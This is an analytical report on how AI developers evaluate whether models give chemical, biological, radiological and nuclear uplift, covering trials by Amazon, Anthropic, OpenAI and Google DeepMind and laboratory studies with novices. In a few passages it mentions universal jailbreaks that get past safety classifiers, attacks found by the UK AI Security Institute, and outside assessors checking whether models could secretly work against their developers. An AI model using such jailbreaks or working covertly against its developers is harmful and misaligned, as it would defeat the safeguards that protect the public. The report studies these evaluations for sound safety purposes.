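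For the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not finished a degree in the field. The researchers left out complete beginners because they thought such people couldn't act on the model's instructions. They also left out people with more training, who might be able to plan an attack without the model. The nuclear task had no minimum requirement. It was about acquiring and smuggling nuclear material, which ordinary physics courses don't teach.

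Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a fixed budget. The researchers divided the participants in each domain into three groups of similar size:

- The control-only group worked for one six-hour session with a search engine and no model.
- The treatment-only group worked for one six-hour session with the model.
- The crossover group worked for six hours without the model, then came back for a four-hour session to revise their plans with it.

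The treatment-only group's results show whether the model helps people write a plan from scratch, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. The crossover group's results show whether it helps them improve a plan they already have (revisionist uplift). No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the crossover group's improvement could have come from the four extra hours of work. That would make revisionist uplift look larger than it was.

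At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Staff first removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. The technical experts had advanced scientific training, specific weapons expertise or long experience with nuclear reactors. The operational experts had studied terrorism and organised crime, or had worked against them in the military, intelligence services or police.

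The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success. The operational experts estimated how likely the attacker was to carry out the non-scientific parts of each stage and to avoid being caught. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would work. If two experts differed by at least 3 points on a scale or 30 percentage points on a probability, another expert also graded the plan.

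Gupta and colleagues don't give the cost in money, but the sessions alone took about 3,900 hours of participants' time. If the revised plans count separately, the experts had about 700 plans to grade, or roughly 2,800 to 4,200 gradings at four to six per plan.

The study's counts are slightly inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531 participants, not 527. The conclusion mentions 67 experts, but the recruitment section lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, a total of 78, though some may have done both jobs. Neither discrepancy is large enough to affect the main results.

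### What Amazon counted as material uplift

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material if, on at least one measure, it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level and equaled at least 10 percent of the scale (one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on a probability). Both conditions had to hold when participants wrote a plan and when they revised one.

The researchers also applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for significance stricter when a study makes many comparisons. Without it, a study that made 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if the model had no effect (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The correction divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 would have to be significant at the 0.25 percent level.

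These rules prevent many false alarms, but they also make it easier to miss real uplift. Suppose, for illustration, that scores on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the correction covers 20 comparisons, and the model actually raises scores by one point. With 45 people using the model and 90 in the comparison group, the trial would find a significant improvement on that measure only about 40 percent of the time. Testing many measures gives the trial more chances to detect the effect, but requiring the effect to appear in revised plans too makes detection less likely.

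On some measures, the ten-point condition was impossible to meet. The technical experts gave the biological plans written with the model an average 7 percent chance of delivering the weapon, so the difference would have been only 7 points even if they had given the plans written without it no chance. An increase from 1 percent to 7 percent would make success seven times as likely, but the trial wouldn't have counted it as material. The nuclear plans had the same problem, with averages of 8 and 9 percent. The trial could still have detected uplift in these domains on other measures, such as accuracy, but its failure to do so is weaker evidence against uplift than the number of participants suggests.

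### Expert-level help in every domain, uplift in one

The experts also compared the model's instruction with that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The criterion required at least 10 percent of the sample to reach the teacher's level, and the model met it in all four domains. Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift in only one domain.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
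|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans made with the model | 90 | 94 | 78 | 91 |
| Expert-level instruction (criterion: 10%) | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of delivery (criterion) | 11% (55%) | 7% (26%) | 23% (7%) | 8% (17%) |
| Chance of mass casualties (criterion) | 11% (3%) | 2.6% (4%) | 21% (2%) | Not assessed |
| Material uplift | No | No | Yes | No |

The two results are compatible because the expert-level rating involves no comparison with people who lacked the model. If good instructions are already available online, a model can teach as well as a professor without improving its users' plans much. Good instruction also doesn't guarantee a workable plan. In the chemical domain, 69 percent of the sample reached expert level, but the technical experts thought the average plan had only an 11 percent chance of delivering the weapon.

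A reviewer who looked only at the quality of the model's answers would have thought all four domains needed stronger safeguards, but comparison with the control group clearly showed that need only in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and doesn't distinguish the dangerous cases from the rest.

The radiological finding is not entirely clear either. The rule required uplift in both writing and revising plans, but the written account of the results mentions significant uplift only in writing, on technical measures. The technical experts gave plans written with the model from the start an average 28 percent chance of delivery, compared with 17 percent for plans revised with it. In the chemical domain, the model helped with the operational side of revised plans but gave no technical uplift.

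The criteria for the chance of success came from past attacks and differ widely. Of 387 known chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent, 214 led to its use, so the criterion was 55 percent. For radiological plots, it was 7 percent (3 of 42). The chemical plans' 11 percent chance of success was therefore far below their own criterion but would have exceeded the radiological one. Comparing the success of a model's users with that of attackers who had no model makes sense, but the radiological criterion is based on only three cases, and one more would have raised it considerably.

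Another criterion was that at least 70 percent of the plans made with the model involve technical instruction from it. The share was 96 percent or more in all four domains. Reviewers can learn very little from this, because the researchers identified instruction by searching for words such as "procedure" and "gram", which are likely to come up in almost any conversation about laboratory work.

A footnote to the results table applies the 70 percent figure to the chance of success instead, which conflicts with the text. The footnote is probably a mistake, because the same table marks the radiological plans as having exceeded the criterion, yet no domain's chance of success was above 23 percent.

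Before wider release, Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model on examples targeting the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and by updating the software that moderates its conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested with the same framework, but they give no figures. If users got around the new safeguards, the retest would no longer be a good guide to what they could do with the model.

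Nobody carried out any of the plans, so both the original findings and the retest depend on experts' estimates of what would have happened. The participants had only hours to write their plans, while a real attacker could take months, so the researchers asked the experts not to mark plans down merely for being brief. A plan that left out a crucial step still lost points, though with more time its author might have noticed the gap, with or without the model's help.

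### Can a developer's own reviewers be independent?

A reviewer who finds a danger may delay a product that their employer wants to sell. At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the advisory group and can reject its advice. Amazon's study has 11 authors. Five work at Amazon, two worked there during the study, and four work at Nemesys Insights, a separate company. Critics can reasonably ask whether reviewers in this position would report a serious problem.

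Blind grading addresses part of this objection. The graders in Amazon's trial didn't know which plans the model had helped with, so they couldn't protect the model by giving those plans lower marks. But the people who designed the trial also chose the ten-point condition and the requirement for uplift in both writing and revising, and those choices could affect the result as much as the grades. Gupta and colleagues fixed their criteria in advance, which should prevent anyone from choosing a convenient rule after seeing the data. But they cite no public record of the criteria from before the trial, so outsiders have to take their word for it.

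The study found a problem and Amazon published it, which counts in the company's favour. Employees there can evidently report bad news about a model. It's harder to know what would have happened if more training hadn't solved the problem and the only option left had been to cancel the release.

OpenAI has responded to such concerns by bringing in outsiders, but they don't share in the decision. Its 2025 framework lets the advisory group ask for independent expert opinions, which form part of the evidence. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company also set out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

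OpenAI argues that the programme's public reports by independent assessors show people more clearly how developers manage risks, and that the assessors may find failures the company didn't anticipate. It also presents the programme as a step towards meeting its commitments under a White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs.

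Critics compare these terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September 2026. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argued in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

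Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

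The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

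Under these terms, a report of a serious problem would be quite credible, because the assessors would have found it despite the restrictions. A favourable report would be harder to interpret, since the assessors might not have seen the important evidence. This is still better than a purely internal review, in which outsiders learn only what the company chooses to publish.

The programme does little to settle the objection for CBRN reviews, because the first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers. None of the four organisations is assigned to repeat OpenAI's biological tests or check the advisory group's conclusions from them. Outsiders have tested OpenAI's models on biology before, as SecureBio did with ChatGPT agent. But in its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises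 third-party evaluations of a model's capabilities only if it decides that a release needs deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

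## What did developers decide when models reached the lower thresholds in 2025?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because it might be able to help people with little training or few resources make a CBRN weapon. None of the companies had established that its model could do so. Each had mixed results and relied more on its judgement of the evidence as a whole than on any single score.

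### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Before May 2025, it had released no model that needed more than ASL-2. A model needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it crosses Anthropic's CBRN threshold, which concerns models that could help people with a basic technical background.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. It gives these criteria and results for biology:

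| Test | Criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| VCT, with images | 22.1% (average expert) | Above | Above |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 | 17 | 17 |
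| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A complete, workable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |
| Four LAB-Bench tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The planning trial comes closest to measuring the ability that the capability threshold describes. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent for people with Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people with Opus 4. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), which compares seven developers, lists no other trial of this kind.

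Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times is below 2.8, so the risk was acceptable under the criterion. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out ASL-3, which seems reasonable for such small groups. It reports the average scores of both the control group and the Opus 4 group as plus or minus 13 points. Even if the 13 points are the spread among participants rather than the uncertainty of the average, the plausible range for the ratio with groups of nine is about 1.8 to 3.6. The ratio would have passed 2.8 if the control group had scored just three points lower.

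The upper criterion had a different flaw. It required five times the control group's score, but that group scored 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have reached only four times its score. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' average scores, it was also out of reach, because the difference could not exceed 0.75. The trial could help to clear a model, but on that reading it couldn't have shown what Anthropic had defined as significant added risk.

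The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored above the upper line on one virology task and between the lines on the other, though both scores counted the best of five attempts. It did slightly worse on the weapons questions than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic had little confidence in the manual grading. VCT was no longer useful because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on it.

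Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. Anthropic set no numerical threshold for this exercise and asked the specialists whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase risk. They reported that Opus 4 posed substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial had also made critical mistakes.

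Anthropic tested versions of each model from several points in training and gave the decision-makers the highest scores. One internal team wrote the capability report and another criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then concluded that they could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and released it under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". They ruled out the need for ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes.

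If Anthropic had applied its criteria mechanically, it could not have cleared Sonnet 4 either. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were in the zone that calls for more evaluation, and the model beat the experts on VCT. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 because the model gave people less help in the trial and Deloitte found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. The trial used an early and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, but Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change its decision.

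Anthropic had made part of the Opus 4 decision before it saw these results. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after releasing Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protection even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards ready early and expected to improve them through use. The test results therefore better explain why Anthropic couldn't drop the safeguards than why it built them.

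The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI models that read prompts and replies in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's defences. According to Anthropic's separate report on the safeguards, the worst of these draw out detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. Anthropic worried less about the model revealing single facts, because it expected an attacker to need repeated help over a long period.

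The company also used slower, more powerful classifiers to look for jailbreaks after the fact, paid outsiders to report them, and exempted vetted users from some of the blocking. To make the model's weights harder to steal, it began limiting how fast data could leave its systems and required a second person to approve access. Anthropic designed these security measures to stop criminals and terrorists, but not state hackers who single out the company.

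All the published evidence behind this CBRN determination is about biological risks. Anthropic ran no chemical tests itself and relied on government institutes' analyses. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested the models for nuclear and radiological risks. It shares only high-level results with Anthropic, which doesn't publish them.

### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Its system card compares the model with experts but gives fewer explicit criteria than Anthropic's. Like OpenAI's other models, ChatGPT agent beat the average human on virology troubleshooting and the 80th-percentile expert on tacit knowledge. None of them beat the median expert on the short-answer version of ProtocolQA, but ChatGPT agent came closest.

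OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that didn't refuse. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. Its knowledge was close to a specialist's, but it was weaker at tasks that required it to use tools and act. The experts thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. It still got details wrong, which they thought could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

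SecureBio gave ChatGPT agent ten World-Class Biology questions that depended on searching the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the gap is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the whole set.

OpenAI ran a trial with novices too, but it used a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent and counted the trial as a test of the safeguards. The novices were contractors with scientific or technical training outside biology. They took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and other ordinary resources, and one with ChatGPT agent available. Their average score on questions about a toxin was 44.7 percent without the model and 50.5 percent with it. On questions about a bacterium, it was 37.8 percent without the model and 36.9 percent with it.

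OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, of 0.6 standard deviations, and found none, but the trial could have missed a smaller benefit. The result also isn't comparable with Anthropic's, because Anthropic's participants used models without safeguards and had up to two days.

OpenAI concluded that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High anyway. It reasoned that its previous models had already been "on the cusp" of that level, and that a series of small improvements could bring a model to that level even if each looked minor.

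That argument fits GPT-5 less well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August and again treated it as High, but SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. OpenAI published these results for GPT-5's reasoning version:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| HPCT | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| MBCT | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |

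The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse scored 42.9 percent on HPCT, almost 11 points below the ordinary version. On one of Anthropic's virology tasks, the final models also outscored the versions without safety training. These results suggest that testers should run both versions and use the higher score.

The GPT-5 system card does give one indicative threshold, for TroubleshootingBench, a test of 156 questions on 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI set it at 36.4 percent, the 80th-percentile score among twelve experts with PhDs who took the test. GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested, one point ahead of o3. In its commentary, OpenAI doesn't say whether either model passed the threshold, so the threshold seems to have played little part in the decision.

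OpenAI again reported no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, and described GPT-5 as still on the cusp of it. It treated the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" in case later updates were more capable. GPT-5's High status is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the model was. OpenAI had placed its models before ChatGPT agent, including o3, just short of High, even though o3 scored about the same as GPT-5.

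OpenAI described its safeguards most fully for ChatGPT agent. It trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable answers on research that an attacker could also use. A fast classifier then checked every conversation for biology-related content, and a slower reasoning model judged whether that content was dangerous. OpenAI reports that the classifier caught 96 percent of biology-related content, and that the reasoning model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test.

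About 35 percent of what the reasoning model flagged in that test was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to reduce misses, even though they would sometimes block legitimate users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched them. The company acknowledged that people might find more attacks after release, but argued that this would be hard and that it could find and ban those who tried.

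### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 2025) concludes that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN weapons but leaves open whether it had reached the critical capability level.

The company tested Deep Think on public multiple-choice sets and had specialists grade its answers to open questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. It also commissioned outside testers, whose work included chemistry. The company did not publish a score that would trigger the CBRN alert. Deep Think did better than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice set. Its answers to the open questions were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but they didn't consistently get an attacker past all the main bottlenecks.

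Eight internal and seven external experts then worked through attack scenarios with the model and estimated how much it would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their baseline estimates varied, but they thought that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Google DeepMind says it concluded that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold mainly because of this exercise and the model's general capabilities. The company used early test results to help choose the scenarios, then relied largely on the experts' judgement to decide whether there was an alert. In the usual account of an alert threshold, a test score triggers the expert review.

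The alert threshold is an early warning, so a model can reach it without reaching the critical level. Deep Think helped with some stages of some attacks, but the critical level at the time required a substantial increase in a low-resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for hacking, but not the critical level.

Google DeepMind couldn't determine whether Deep Think had reached the critical level for CBRN weapons, so as a precaution it added measures to stop the model from giving dangerous answers and limited how much people could use it. Automated systems checked past use for signs of misuse, and people, including weapons specialists, reviewed what those systems flagged. The company's protection of the model's weights already met the standard for the critical level. Before launch, its internal Responsibility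 and Safety Council reviewed a safety case based on these measures.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), from November, concludes that the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached neither the critical level nor the CBRN alert threshold. Experts found minimal uplift over the web in all four domains. In biology, chemistry and radiology, the benefit was mostly saved time. Answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable but contained little new information. Outside testers in biology and chemistry thought the model could save trained users time but was of minimal use to people with less training and sometimes hindered them.

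The company also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used several models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It kept its CBRN safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench and about the same on VCT, but it didn't trigger the alert that Deep Think had triggered three months earlier. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September to define the critical level by expected harm, and its assessments put less weight on capability in isolation. Expected harm is closer to what people care about, but the change makes the two results hard to compare. The August alert may have been a false alarm, or the new threshold may be less sensitive.

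Google DeepMind also reports that later analysis "confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. The company doesn't describe the analysis or say whether it used the old or the new definition.

### How the decisions compare

| Model | Main reason for concern | Main reason for doubt | Finding on the capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May) | 2.53 times uplift in planning; 83% on one virology task | Critical mistakes by every participant | Could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold | ASL-3, as a precaution |
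| ChatGPT agent (July) | Gains over models already close to High | No large effect in the novice trial | No definitive evidence of High | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5 (August) | Future updates might cross the threshold | About as capable as o3 | No definitive evidence of High | High, mainly for readiness |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Experts saw substantial uplift at some stages | Gaps at key bottlenecks | Alert reached; critical level undetermined, later judged not reached | Extra safeguards and a safety case |
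| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Higher scores on LAB-Bench | Minimal uplift over the web | Neither alert nor critical level reached | Kept as a precaution |

### Moving the burden of proof

Anthropic's virology tasks show how a precautionary determination affects the outcome. A score below 50 percent counts as evidence that a model is safe enough for ASL-2, and a score above 80 percent counts as evidence that it needs ASL-3. A score of 72 percent falls between the two, so the decision depends on the company's default. If the company needs proof of danger before it adds ASL-3 safeguards, it will leave them out, as it would at 30 percent. Under a precautionary approach, it will add them, as it would at 90 percent, because it doesn't have proof that the model is safe without them.

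Medicine regulators use the stricter default, under which a manufacturer has to show that a new drug is acceptably safe before selling it. Google DeepMind wrote a version of this rule into its procedure in 2025. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), it designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly.

A developer can make such a determination while thinking the model is probably harmless, because the cost rule can justify safeguards when the probability of danger is only about 9 percent. "We could not rule it out" is consistent with a probability of 9 percent or 90 percent, and none of the three companies published a probability.

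How much it helps to move the burden of proof also depends on the standard of proof, which the developer sets. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 despite two virology scores in the uncertain zone, and it ruled out ASL-4 for Opus 4 while describing its work on ASL-4 threats as preliminary. Both decisions may well have been right, since Sonnet 4 was clearly weaker and Opus 4 had made little progress on the tests for ASL-4. But a company that wanted to avoid adding safeguards could use the same freedom to rule out a threshold on weak evidence.

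### Is it better to wait for proof?

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, started from the decision on Opus 4 and asked whether biorisk evaluations measure a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons. The main attraction of a precautionary determination, and the main complaint against it, is that it lets a developer act without settling that question.

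Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other developers to act. Its February 2026 post, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, admits that this mostly didn't happen. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. The post calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and concludes that the company's uncertainty made for "a weak external case" for action across the industry. Competitors can reasonably reply that nobody has shown there is a problem.

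Once developers have applied safeguards as a precaution, they may also have less incentive to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic was still studying whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 and said it might return the model to ASL-2. Nine months later, it still reported substantial uncertainty about whether its models had passed its thresholds. OpenAI was still treating new models as High in August 2026.

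A firm finding on Opus 4, in either direction, would also have helped with other models, because developers could have checked their screening tests against a known case.

The main argument for applying stronger safeguards before studies are finished is that the studies take time. Anthropic argues that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine its status. By early August 2025, about three months after releasing Opus 4, the company had already published test results for its successor, Opus 4.1. A developer that waited for a long laboratory study would have to delay each model or release it with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

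A company can also loosen safeguards that prove needless, but it can't take back help that an attacker received because safeguards were missing. In 2026, Anthropic judged that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

Acting before proof is therefore the better choice for these thresholds. The argument would be weaker at a level where the safeguards were so expensive that a company had to give up a release, because a needless precaution would then cost much more. The argument also doesn't justify ending the investigation once the safeguards are in place. A developer could add them at once and commit to publishing, within six months for example, either a firm finding or an explanation of why it still has none. Google DeepMind came closest to this with its later finding on Deep Think, but without the analysis behind that finding, other developers can't learn which of the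 August results had been misleading.

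## How well does a high or low score predict real help to an attacker?

A high score on a biology test is a fairly good sign that a model can help a beginner with work done on a computer, but a much weaker sign that it can help in a laboratory. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with some of the best models of 2025 finished the main work no more often than novices without them. A low score is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's best performance, asked about the right skills and tested the version that people will use.

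The ideal test would give groups of novices several models with very different scores and measure whether uplift rises with the score. Anthropic's 2025 planning trial came closest by comparing two models. Opus 4 scored higher than Sonnet 4 on both virology tasks and also helped participants more. However, two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the participants only wrote plans. The other trials mostly test whether high-scoring models help at all.

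### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Seventy-six could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

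Participants received no instruction in the techniques and no written procedures, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 people without access (6.6 percent).

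A gap of one person could easily be chance, but the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. Because so few people finished, at least 13 of the 77 people with models would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

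After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the interval allows a success rate with AI of anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. AI would hinder novices at the low end, perhaps by giving them confident but wrong advice, while a developer would struggle to deny that the uplift at the high end was meaningful.

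The analysis gives an 85.5 percent chance that AI provides some benefit. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, there is about a 13 percent chance that AI at least doubles the success rate. Anterola and colleagues gave a 10 percent chance of a doubling as an example of an alert threshold, so a result that sounds reassuring could still trigger an alert. However, their example refers to the success of a whole attack, while the estimate here is for one task.

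The trial found no significant uplift, but that doesn't show there was no uplift. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, because these results would be very surprising if those models had made novices five times as likely to succeed at a typical task.

The participants' partial progress also suggests a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of people without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen, though the trial can't show that.

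### Why good answers didn't produce good laboratory work

Experts write most test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found that 40 percent of the people with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of an experiment can show what went wrong. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to be enough. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

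The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. In the DNA task, people had to choose the right pieces and a way to join them before doing any practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

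Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 56 people had, in their last attempt, used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). The higher figure may overstate the group's practical skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the reanalysis shows that many people failed at choosing a combination and method, which required no manual skill.

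The trial is less reassuring about newer models because poor lab technique did not cause all the failures, and better advice might have prevented some of them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with poorly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but this has not yet been tested.

Another possible reason for the gap is that test questions are too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the unclear images and conflicting observations common in daily laboratory work. A model could score well on such tests and still misread a beginner's blurry photograph.

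Experts also failed to predict the trial's result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the result was known, including biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists' median was 40 percent. Developers often ask specialists to estimate how much a model would help an attacker, as Amazon did in its planning trial. This survey is a reason to treat such estimates with caution.

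The same survey suggests that even a perfect measurement of laboratory uplift would give a developer only part of the information it needs. The forecasters considered an imaginary repeat in which 25 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of people without them. Given this fivefold uplift, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only about doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent.

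### Tests on a computer and a smaller laboratory trial

Novices get much more help from models when the work is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding or design task under one of those two conditions.

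The novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, an increase of about three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure slightly overstates the change because it is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong).

On VCT, the virology test that many developers use, novices scored 5.1 percent without models and 27.7 percent with them, while experts without models scored 22.2 percent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score. The overall effect is too large to dismiss, even though most of these results rest on the same ten people, some participants had experience testing models, and the average combines tasks with very different results.

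However, these results can't show that VCT scores predict success in the laboratory. Zhang and colleagues tested people on the same kinds of questions that developers use to screen models. If a model can answer a question correctly, a person who copies its answer will get it right too.

The only task set where models didn't help novices was a long virology design task, in which the researchers gave everyone the published paper that explained the underlying method. Novices without models scored 58.2 percent and those with models scored 53.4 percent. The researchers think the paper removed most of the advantage, because participants no longer had to find it. The comparison is imperfect because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If the researchers' explanation is right, how much a model helps an attacker depends heavily on what the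 attacker has already found.

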